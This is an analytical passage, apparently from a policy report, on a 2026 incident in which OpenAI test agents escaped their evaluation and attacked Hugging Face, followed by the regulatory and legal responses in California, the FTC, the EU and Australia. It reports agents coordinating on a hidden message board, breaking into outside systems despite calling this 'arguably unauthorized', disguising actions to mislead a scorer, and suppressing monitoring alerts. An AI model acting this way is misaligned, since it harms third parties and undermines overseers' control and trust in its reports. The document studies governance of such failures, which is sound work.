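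OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message that an agent left for other agents to 12 May, two months before the attack, and the first unauthorised use of the internet to 26 May. An internal team noticed both behaviours late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to an improvised message board that the agents were using, and decided to let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing. The leaders responsible for that response did not know that the board existed.

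By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI later invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and died down over the next two days. According to Axios, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into accounts on other services.

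Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company reported the attack to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but could not tell which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

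On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI employees described the message board. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis.

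### A company as the victim

Hugging Face was an identifiable victim. The link between product and injury is firmer here than in any of the chatbot cases because OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. But the injury was small compared with a death. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets, and it apologised to users for the disruption. In its disclosure, it mentioned no injured person and did not estimate the cost.

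Hugging Face also asked for no new law. OpenAI's (2026) announcement admitting responsibility quoted Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who was "grateful for the collaboration" and argued that AI safety depends on giving every defender broad access to AI. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its special-access programme for cyber capabilities. Hugging Face did complain about the safety filters on other companies' models, which had blocked analysis of the attack records because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff used a freely available model instead.

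Hugging Face works with many AI developers, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with them, unlike the bereaved parents in the chatbot cases. The people whose accounts the agents used on other services might have been angrier, but OpenAI did not name them.

### An incident report and a leaked memo

Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and from reviewers it chose. OpenAI wrote its report for publication after the event, when state attorneys general were already asking questions. Its published conclusions may differ from what its staff told one another in June. Addison Yeaman's 1963 memo at Brown & Williamson, by contrast, was valuable as evidence because he wrote it for colleagues and did not expect the public to read it.

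Even so, OpenAI admitted in the report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Together with the observations of late May and the alert of 27 June, this admission comes close to showing that the company ignored a danger. It is unclear how well anyone understood the danger at the time. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether anyone on call argued for stopping the test, or why the team that saw the messages in May failed to alert the people handling the July outage. The original tickets and staff messages would help to answer both questions.

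The outside review could not fill this gap because OpenAI restricted it. The reviewers could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI itself. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope, and the company could remove any non-public information from the text. The reviewers stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

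Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting reviewers in. They wrote that these considerations influenced some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. A reviewer who needs the company's invitation to come back is in a weaker position than an official with a subpoena or a paralegal with copies of the company's documents.

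In some respects the review was better evidence than a leak. OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, far more than a single employee could easily leak. A collection that size is also harder to dismiss as a few lines taken out of context, as Meta did with the messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed. In one of the passages that OpenAI published, an agent's reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", and the agents continued anyway. That is alarming evidence about the model, but it doesn't show what any manager knew.

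Publishing a report also lets the company describe its failure in its own terms. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. The August report was more self-critical, but Forlini noticed that it left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, wrote in September that Reuters had just linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Damning internal documents were therefore only partly available. A subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, which Axios reported in August, might bring out the rest.

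### Whether lay people saw a harm

The attack had no human attacker, and many journalists covered it as a story about machines escaping control, as in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Others compared the agents to a student cheating on an exam, which was easy to follow because OpenAI had first said that the agents were after the test's answers.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the exam answers. The agents' messages show that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly assumed it would reject answers obtained by a forbidden route. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Forlini explained this clearly on the day the reports came out. Two weeks later Mission Local still gave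 the slightly inaccurate account that the attack was essentially an attempt to steal the answers, probably because it is simpler to explain.

Each way of telling the story explains part of the event and obscures another part. The incident seems familiar but not very frightening when described as cheating on an exam, and frightening but like a film when described as a machine going rogue. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader called the incident "the plot of terminator 2", and another replied that it was the third film. A reporter for Fortune (2026) explained that the models had been trying to complete a task rather than to do harm, but could not decide whether this was "more or less scary". These are only a few reactions, but they suggest why a break-in by software does not provoke the plain anger that followed the elixir deaths.

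In 2024, as Mission Local recalls, eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical", and some technology executives dismissed them as science fiction. After July 2026 it was much harder to say that about agents escaping a test. The legislature's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI's admission, so at least some lawmakers understood it well enough to act. Lay people can also understand a stolen file. But the condition was only partly met, because the more serious harm was still a forecast, and Forlini had to ask readers to imagine an attack on a bank or a hospital.

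Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had got out of their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing. These disclosures weaken any claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, and they strengthen the case for a rule that binds the whole industry. They may also reduce the blame on each company, since a failure that several leading companies share can start to look like a normal part of testing. They don't establish how common such incidents are, because the companies came forward after the Hugging Face attack had given them a reason to search their own records, and a company that searched less thoroughly would have had less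 to disclose.

### Why SB 53 did not reach the attack

California already had authority over frontier AI companies, but it did not cover this attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The duty to report covers only critical safety incidents, which SB 53 defines in four clauses. The table compares the events of July with the wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public database of AI laws.

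| Clause of the definition | What happened | Reportable |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury | No |
| (2) Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without human supervision, but no reported deaths and no sign of $1 billion in damage | No |
| (3) Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, and nobody was reported hurt | No |
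| (4) Deception of the developer to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents altered records of their own actions during a hacking test | Arguable |

The first three clauses do not apply because the attack did not cause a large enough injury. The attack otherwise fit clause (3) almost exactly, since hundreds of agents acted for days without OpenAI's knowledge. It was also a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct underlying clause (2). OpenAI would have had to file a report if the law had required one whenever a developer lost control of a model and an outsider was harmed.

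Clause (4) is harder because it does not require an injury. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised actions, all on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to mislead the scorer, which OpenAI ran, so a lawyer could call this deception of the developer. The act makes an exception for evaluations only in clause (4), and only for those "designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local's description of the reporting rules as limited to incidents outside an evaluation is therefore too broad. ExploitGym was designed to measure the ability to exploit software, not to tempt a model into falsifying its own records.

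The argument for reporting would then depend on whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot", with agents able to "take dangerous actions that no human directed", supports the view that it did. OpenAI could respond that the disguised actions were minor and that the agents had been chasing a test score. The state's reading is reasonable, but the text allows others. Snow also testified sixteen days before METR and Redwood published their findings on the altered records. In its later statement to Mission Local, the office still maintained that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

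A report under the act would have given the state little information. It has to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the company was using the model internally. If the fifteen-day limit had started on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company's announcement.

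Earlier reports might have mattered more. A duty to report agents that had escaped their limits, even when no one was injured, could have covered the signs that OpenAI's team saw in late May, and the state would have known by mid-June. If the alert of 27 June had triggered the duty instead, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Even with an earlier report, OES probably could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the test.

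Other parts of SB 53 did apply to OpenAI's internal work. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the risk of a model in internal use evading oversight, so the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The act also requires public reports on individual models, but only when a company makes a model available to others, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model.

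### Wiener, Newsom's office and OpenAI

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said. He was running for Congress at the time and had received substantial donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, so he had political reasons to emphasise his record on AI safety, though not obviously to criticise OpenAI.

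Wiener is right that SB 1047 addressed this kind of failure more directly, but the bill might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI could not have used the bill's shutdown switch against an attack it had not noticed. The bill's outside audits were more relevant, since an auditor might have questioned how OpenAI's teams shared warnings, but an annual audit could have missed a problem that developed over two months. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, claimed only that with SB 1047 the state could already have begun working out mandatory audits. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna said that the federal government should regulate AI instead.

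Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected the criticism, replying that the question ignored SB 53, which the state had "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". When Newsom signed the act, his office likewise praised its yearly recommendations for updates (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). But the review required by the statute covers only three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Department of Technology does not have to review "critical safety incident", the definition that kept the attack outside the reporting duty. Legislators can amend that definition at any time. Nine days after Mission Local published the reply, Newsom asked state agencies in his executive order to consider a wider reporting duty.

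OpenAI's position changed more. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, and in August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom to argue for alignment with federal standards. It warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the state environmental law that it blamed for making housing much harder to build. On 21 August 2026, a month after it admitted responsibility for the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the act.

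The company wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

This would extend the act, which does not now require a company to monitor its models for such behaviour. It closely matches what happened to Hugging Face, so it could leave out agents that escape a test without touching anyone's confidential information, as OpenAI's agents had apparently done in May. The published wording requires companies to monitor for serious incidents but does not expressly require them to report what they find, although the reporting duty was the part of SB 53 that had failed.

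OpenAI stood to gain from the request. It was already spending heavily on monitoring after the attack, so a legal duty to monitor would cost it little extra and would bind its competitors. Having just caused the problem, it also had good reason to want a rule that made its new precautions look like the industry standard. Neither motive makes the proposal a bad one, and OpenAI later supported measures that would give outsiders a larger role. In September, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, it backed four California bills, including a framework for independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules.

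## The authorities that acted on the 2026 incidents

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, so officials who wanted to act on it had to use other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued under a ban on unfair business practices and under nuisance law, which officials more often use against polluters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also relied on general consumer law. Only the European Commission had powers written for general-purpose AI models, and those powers took effect three weeks after the attack. Australia's Parliament held a hearing after an OpenAI agent opened non-public government files there.

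### From a letter to a lawsuit in California

State attorneys general were among the first officials to respond. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, a coalition of 15 of them wrote to the company. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* gives possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws as the coalition's legal ground. The letter, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026) published, asked for everything OpenAI held on how it discovered the intrusion, on the unreleased model and on its internal reviews. Such a letter cannot compel an answer, but it warns a company that a lawsuit is likely, after which the company must not destroy the relevant records.

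Bonta already had more influence over OpenAI than most of his colleagues. OpenAI began as a non-profit and has its headquarters in San Francisco, so he could have delayed or blocked its plan to become a for-profit company. In September 2025, while he was reviewing that plan, he and Delaware's attorney general wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) quotes him as saying that antitrust, consumer-protection and criminal law all applied to AI. He added, "We're interested in the outcome," and left it to OpenAI to decide how to make its product safer.

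He later approved the restructuring in return for a binding agreement on safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that its terms include an internal committee that reviews each model. The agreement gave him some authority over a frontier AI company before any of the 2026 incidents, but only over that one.

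Bonta, the California Attorney General, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in early September 2026. That month he said at a conference that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 30 September or 1 October (accounts differ), his office served OpenAI with a subpoena covering cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. In a press release, he said that developers must ensure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, in testing or in use. He also invited anyone with information to contact his office. SB 53 would protect a covered OpenAI employee who did so if her report met the act's tests.

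California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about six and a half weeks after the subpoena. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. Suing was a bold step for California because the state benefits from AI investment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

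### Unfair competition

The state's first claim rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, any one of which is enough. On the fraud theory, California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight and in fortified environments. It alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards during testing, broke its own internal policies and continued after evidence showed that its defences could not contain the models.

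Under its fraud theory, the state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that a customer relied on them or lost money. This matters because Hugging Face, the best-known victim, has praised OpenAI's cooperation. The state also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission, and it can argue that this was unfair even if no one was misled.

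Four non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same statute on 12 November. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists incidents at several companies, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Mint reports that the non-profits want the court to block further development of advanced AI models.

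The non-profits are asking for more than Bonta is and have a harder legal task. A 2004 ballot measure requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted resources to respond to the practice. Even if the non-profits meet it, a judge may hesitate to halt an industry under a statute that does not mention AI.

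### Public nuisance

Under California's Civil Code, a public nuisance is an interference with health, or with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so a court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state argues the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. The state also warns that agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks, and argues that people who use connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments.

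Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law reaches beyond land and pollution. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million. The ruling is Bonta's best precedent, and it is why the word "knowingly" matters so much in his complaint. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to a company that had marketed opioids, and a California trial judge rejected similar claims the same year.

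OpenAI is in a weaker position than the opioid companies in one respect, because it was running its agents itself, whereas they could argue that doctors and patients stood between their marketing and the harm. In another respect, the state's case is harder than the lead paint case, because lead stays on the walls while the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. To show a continuing danger, the state relies on other incidents, citing OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

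Bonta shortened this at his press conference to "80 known incidents" and included the Hugging Face attack among them. International Business Times UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent opening a website it was not supposed to visit might count as a loss of control. Until OpenAI or the state publishes the list, readers can tell from the number that such failures were frequent, but not how serious they were.

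### Why the state chose general law

California and federal criminal laws against breaking into computer systems were more obvious choices, but they generally require that a person knowingly sought access, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack. General consumer and nuisance law can apply to a company that was careless about what its software might do.

The other was SB 53, under which the attorney general can seek penalties when a developer makes false safety statements or fails to follow its own safety framework. The state brought neither of its two claims under SB 53, probably because the act's scope is narrow. The state would have had to connect the statements and policies in question to a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, even though the attack had injured nobody. A judge in an unfair competition case does not need to find a risk that large.

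### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

The state seeks an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, restitution, disgorgement (giving up profits made through the misconduct) and civil penalties. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that the state also wants damages, but the title of the complaint lists only penalties and equitable relief.

The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the suit names two, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be about $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. Judges can count violations in other ways, especially when a company has repeated a misleading statement many times. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing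 of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

An injunction would probably matter more than the money. A judge could forbid OpenAI from testing models with their safeguards removed unless it contains and monitors them to a set standard, and could punish later breaches as contempt of court. Writing that standard would be difficult. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to adopt reasonable data security, because it did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. Bonta's lawyers would have to be more exact about a technology that changes every few months, although OpenAI's August report gives them a list of failures to start from.

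Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, objected that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists the measures he said the company had taken since July, including stronger safeguards, detailed public reports and a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

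Other companies have disclosed similar failures, as he says, but an unfair practice does not become lawful because competitors share it, and OpenAI's attack was larger than any of the others on record. The objection is stronger as a criticism of Bonta's priorities, since his office said in September that it was looking at Anthropic too but has so far sued only OpenAI. His lawyers may have started with the company that had published the most evidence against itself.

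No court had ruled on any of this by late November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published about a week after the suit, contains only Bonta's restatement of his case. Defendants in California normally have 30 days from service to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer or motion to dismiss was not due before mid-December.

### How a lawsuit can bring internal documents to light

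The state accuses OpenAI of knowing about dangers and hiding them, but much of the state's published evidence comes from OpenAI's public statements. In two that the Associated Press mentions, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a month later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint also quotes current and former employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

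This evidence does not settle the most important question about the weeks before the attack, which is whether OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of the escape, which could mean either that it knew of the danger or that it was careless. Staff messages and tickets from May and June would show which, but Bonta evidently did not have them when he sued. He says that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. OpenAI had said in October that it looked forward to working with Bonta's office.

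The suit gives the state a stronger way to get evidence than an investigative subpoena. If a company gives an incomplete answer to a subpoena, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce it. Once a case is under way, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI would have to search its staff's messages, hand over the relevant ones and list any that it withheld as confidential legal advice. A judge can fine a party that refuses, or treat a disputed fact as proven against it.

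The public does not see most of this material at first. Documents usually become public when one side attaches them to a request for a ruling or uses them at trial, because judges must give reasons for sealing such records. Messages in which Meta's child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots became public this way in New Mexico's case against the company. Minnesota's 1994 lawsuit against the tobacco companies uncovered far more. By the time the companies settled in 1998, the state had obtained tens of millions of pages, which the companies agreed to keep open to the public.

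OpenAI has several ways to limit what becomes public. It can claim that its lawyers directed its internal investigation, which would make parts of the investigation privileged. It can argue, with some justification, that a detailed record of how agents escaped would help others attack computer systems, and a judge may then restrict who can read that record. It can also settle, as Character.AI did before the Setzer case went to trial. A state can refuse to settle unless the company publishes its documents, as Minnesota did, but Bonta may prefer a quick promise of safer testing.

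### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was conducting an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the probe had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure cannot have caused the probe, though it may have made it more urgent.

The commission's main power over such companies is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. In 1938, the year it passed the new drug law after the elixir deaths, Congress extended the section to protect consumers directly. The standard for deception is much like California's. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

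The words "likely to cause" allow the commission to act before anyone is hurt, and courts have let it apply the section to new technologies. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that it could sue Wyndham, a hotel group, over poor cybersecurity after hackers stole customers' card details. The court rejected Wyndham's argument that Congress had never given the commission power over cybersecurity. The case is a useful precedent for AI, but Wyndham's customers had already been robbed, and the commission would find it harder to show that a test of an unreleased model was likely to harm consumers.

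The FTC can compel companies nationwide to produce documents and testimony, so it can examine several at once, which would answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. Its power to punish is weaker. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling left it with fewer ways to recover money for consumers. Its investigations are normally confidential, and many end without public explanation.

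### The European Commission's powers

The European Union had regulated these models before an exposure forced it to. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents.

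The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can ask a provider for documents and information, and it can fine a company that answers with false or incomplete material. If the answers are insufficient, it can run its own evaluation of the model, with access to the model's inner workings if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2026 the Commission began with information requests, the mildest of these powers, but a company that answered them the way Bonta says OpenAI answered him would risk a fine.

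The European rules also come much closer than SB 53 to covering an attack that injured nobody. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice in 2025 that commits companies to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the act. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 25 July.

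Two features of the act limit what the Commission can do about the events of July. First, the duties were already in force then, but the power to punish breaches was not, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct before that power took effect. Second, the act focuses on what companies sell in Europe and exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is not well suited to a danger that arises inside a laboratory in California. The research model that carried out most of the intrusion was never meant for release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, which gives the Commission a better argument.

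### Australia and the Medicare files

Australia had an identifiable victim, the government itself, but no regulator with power over the model, which was the reverse of Europe's situation. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach became public on 23 September. It is also part of California's case, because Bonta's lawyers refer to attacks on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

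In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government had decided to rely mainly on existing laws rather than pass mandatory rules for high-risk AI. Those laws are poorly suited to the breach. The computer offences in Australia's Criminal Code, like the American ones, depend on a person's intention and knowledge. The Privacy Act places many of its duties on whoever holds personal information, so when an outsider's software opens a government file, one of the first legal questions is whether the agency protected the file well enough.

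Parliament held a hearing on the breach in October. A hearing can put officials and a company on the record, as Congress's 1994 hearing did with tobacco executives, but it cannot fine anyone or order a company to change its testing. An Australian committee also has little power to compel witnesses or documents from a company in San Francisco. The breach may still be politically important because the agent belonged to a foreign developer, the victim was a government with millions of patients' records, and voters need no technical knowledge to object to a stranger opening health files.

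### The powers compared

| Authority | Legal basis | Main powers | Powers date from | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Subpoenas; suits for injunctions, penalties and restitution | Nuisance 1872; unfair competition 1933 | Investigation in September 2026; subpoena around 1 October; suit on 16 November |
| Coalition of 15 state attorneys general | Consumer-protection and privacy laws | Subpoenas and suits, varying by state | Before the incidents | Joint letter on 4 August 2026 |
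| Federal Trade Commission | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Compulsory demands for information; suits and orders | 1914, extended in 1938 | Industry-wide probe, confirmed on 30 September 2026 |
| European Commission | AI Act | Information requests, evaluations, restriction or withdrawal of models, fines | 2 August 2026 | Information requests |
| Australia | Privacy and computer-crime law; Parliament's power to hold inquiries | Hearings; penalties where those laws apply | Privacy Act 1988; computer offences 2001 | Parliamentary hearing in October 2026 |

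### Does general law count as standing authority?

On a plain reading, California already had the authority to act when the attack came to light. Bonta could issue a subpoena or sue without a new statute, and he sued about four months after the attack. His powers also fitted the case better than the labelling offence the FDA used against the elixir in 1937, because deception and nuisance are central to what he thinks OpenAI did wrong.

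General law also has advantages over a specialised act. It covers companies of every size, and models that a company tests but never sells. Its drafters did not have to predict the incident, as SB 53's drafters tried to do. A federal law that displaced state AI rules might leave general consumer law in place, since states use it against every industry. Other states can use the same approach, and the Florida Attorney General's June suit over ChatGPT also relies on a consumer statute and common law.

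The first argument against relying on nuisance law is that nobody will know whether it covers the testing of AI models until judges decide. Appeals could take years, as they did before the FDA lost its tobacco rule. A company that can plausibly dispute an authority's power for that long has less reason to change its conduct than it would under a rule written for AI testing.

Another weakness of the deception theory is that it depends on what a company has promised. OpenAI is open to this claim because it told the public that its testing was secure. A developer that said nothing about its testing would be much harder to sue for fraud, so if Bonta wins, lawyers at other companies may advise them to promise less. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. The two laws are therefore more useful together than alone, though the state has not brought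 a claim under SB 53.

The larger problem is that general law does not require a developer to disclose that it is about to test a dangerous model, let an inspector in or show that its containment works. Both section 5 and the Unfair Competition Law allow a court to stop a practice before it injures anyone, but an official has to know about the practice first. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving in late May, six weeks before the attack began on 11 July. Bonta already had the legal powers he used in November, but he had no reason to use them during those weeks because nobody had told him about the misbehavior.

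For these reasons, the United States had some standing authority over the 2026 incidents. The European Union's authority was clearer in law but took effect just too late, and Australia's was weak. California's attorney general could punish a failure and perhaps force changes afterwards. These powers are valuable while failures are small enough for a company to survive and apologise for. If a model caused a disaster the first time it escaped, the same officials could only bring the same lawsuit, and general law would not have required the company to warn them beforehand.

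## Resignations and dismissals of safety staff in 2026

By the time California sued OpenAI, many people who had worked on frontier AI had warned the public about it. Between July and October 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a joint letter, resigned, or lost their jobs in disputes over how the companies handle danger. These insiders mostly offered opinions, whose value depends on the speaker's expertise and honesty. They also gave some first-hand testimony about what a company did, which other witnesses can confirm or contradict. The tobacco companies' troubles came from documents, which record what people in a company wrote at the time and can prove knowledge that everyone involved would now deny.

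### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier (2026). They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the whole industry.

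The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* also lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a signatory, and names Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, among the non-profits behind the initiative. Only thirteen people had signed the right-to-warn letter two years earlier, and six of them had withheld their names. The new statement shows how far concern had spread inside the companies, but employees take little risk in signing a statement that their boss also signs.

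The signatories of the employees' open letter wanted the means to slow AI development later and took no position on whether to do so now, as the newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstated their request by describing them as urging the government to slow development. Because the letter left that question open, people with quite different views could sign it, and OpenAI and Anthropic could welcome it without changing anything. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The letter expressed the opinion of unusually well-informed people and revealed nothing that a company had hidden.

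### Departures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

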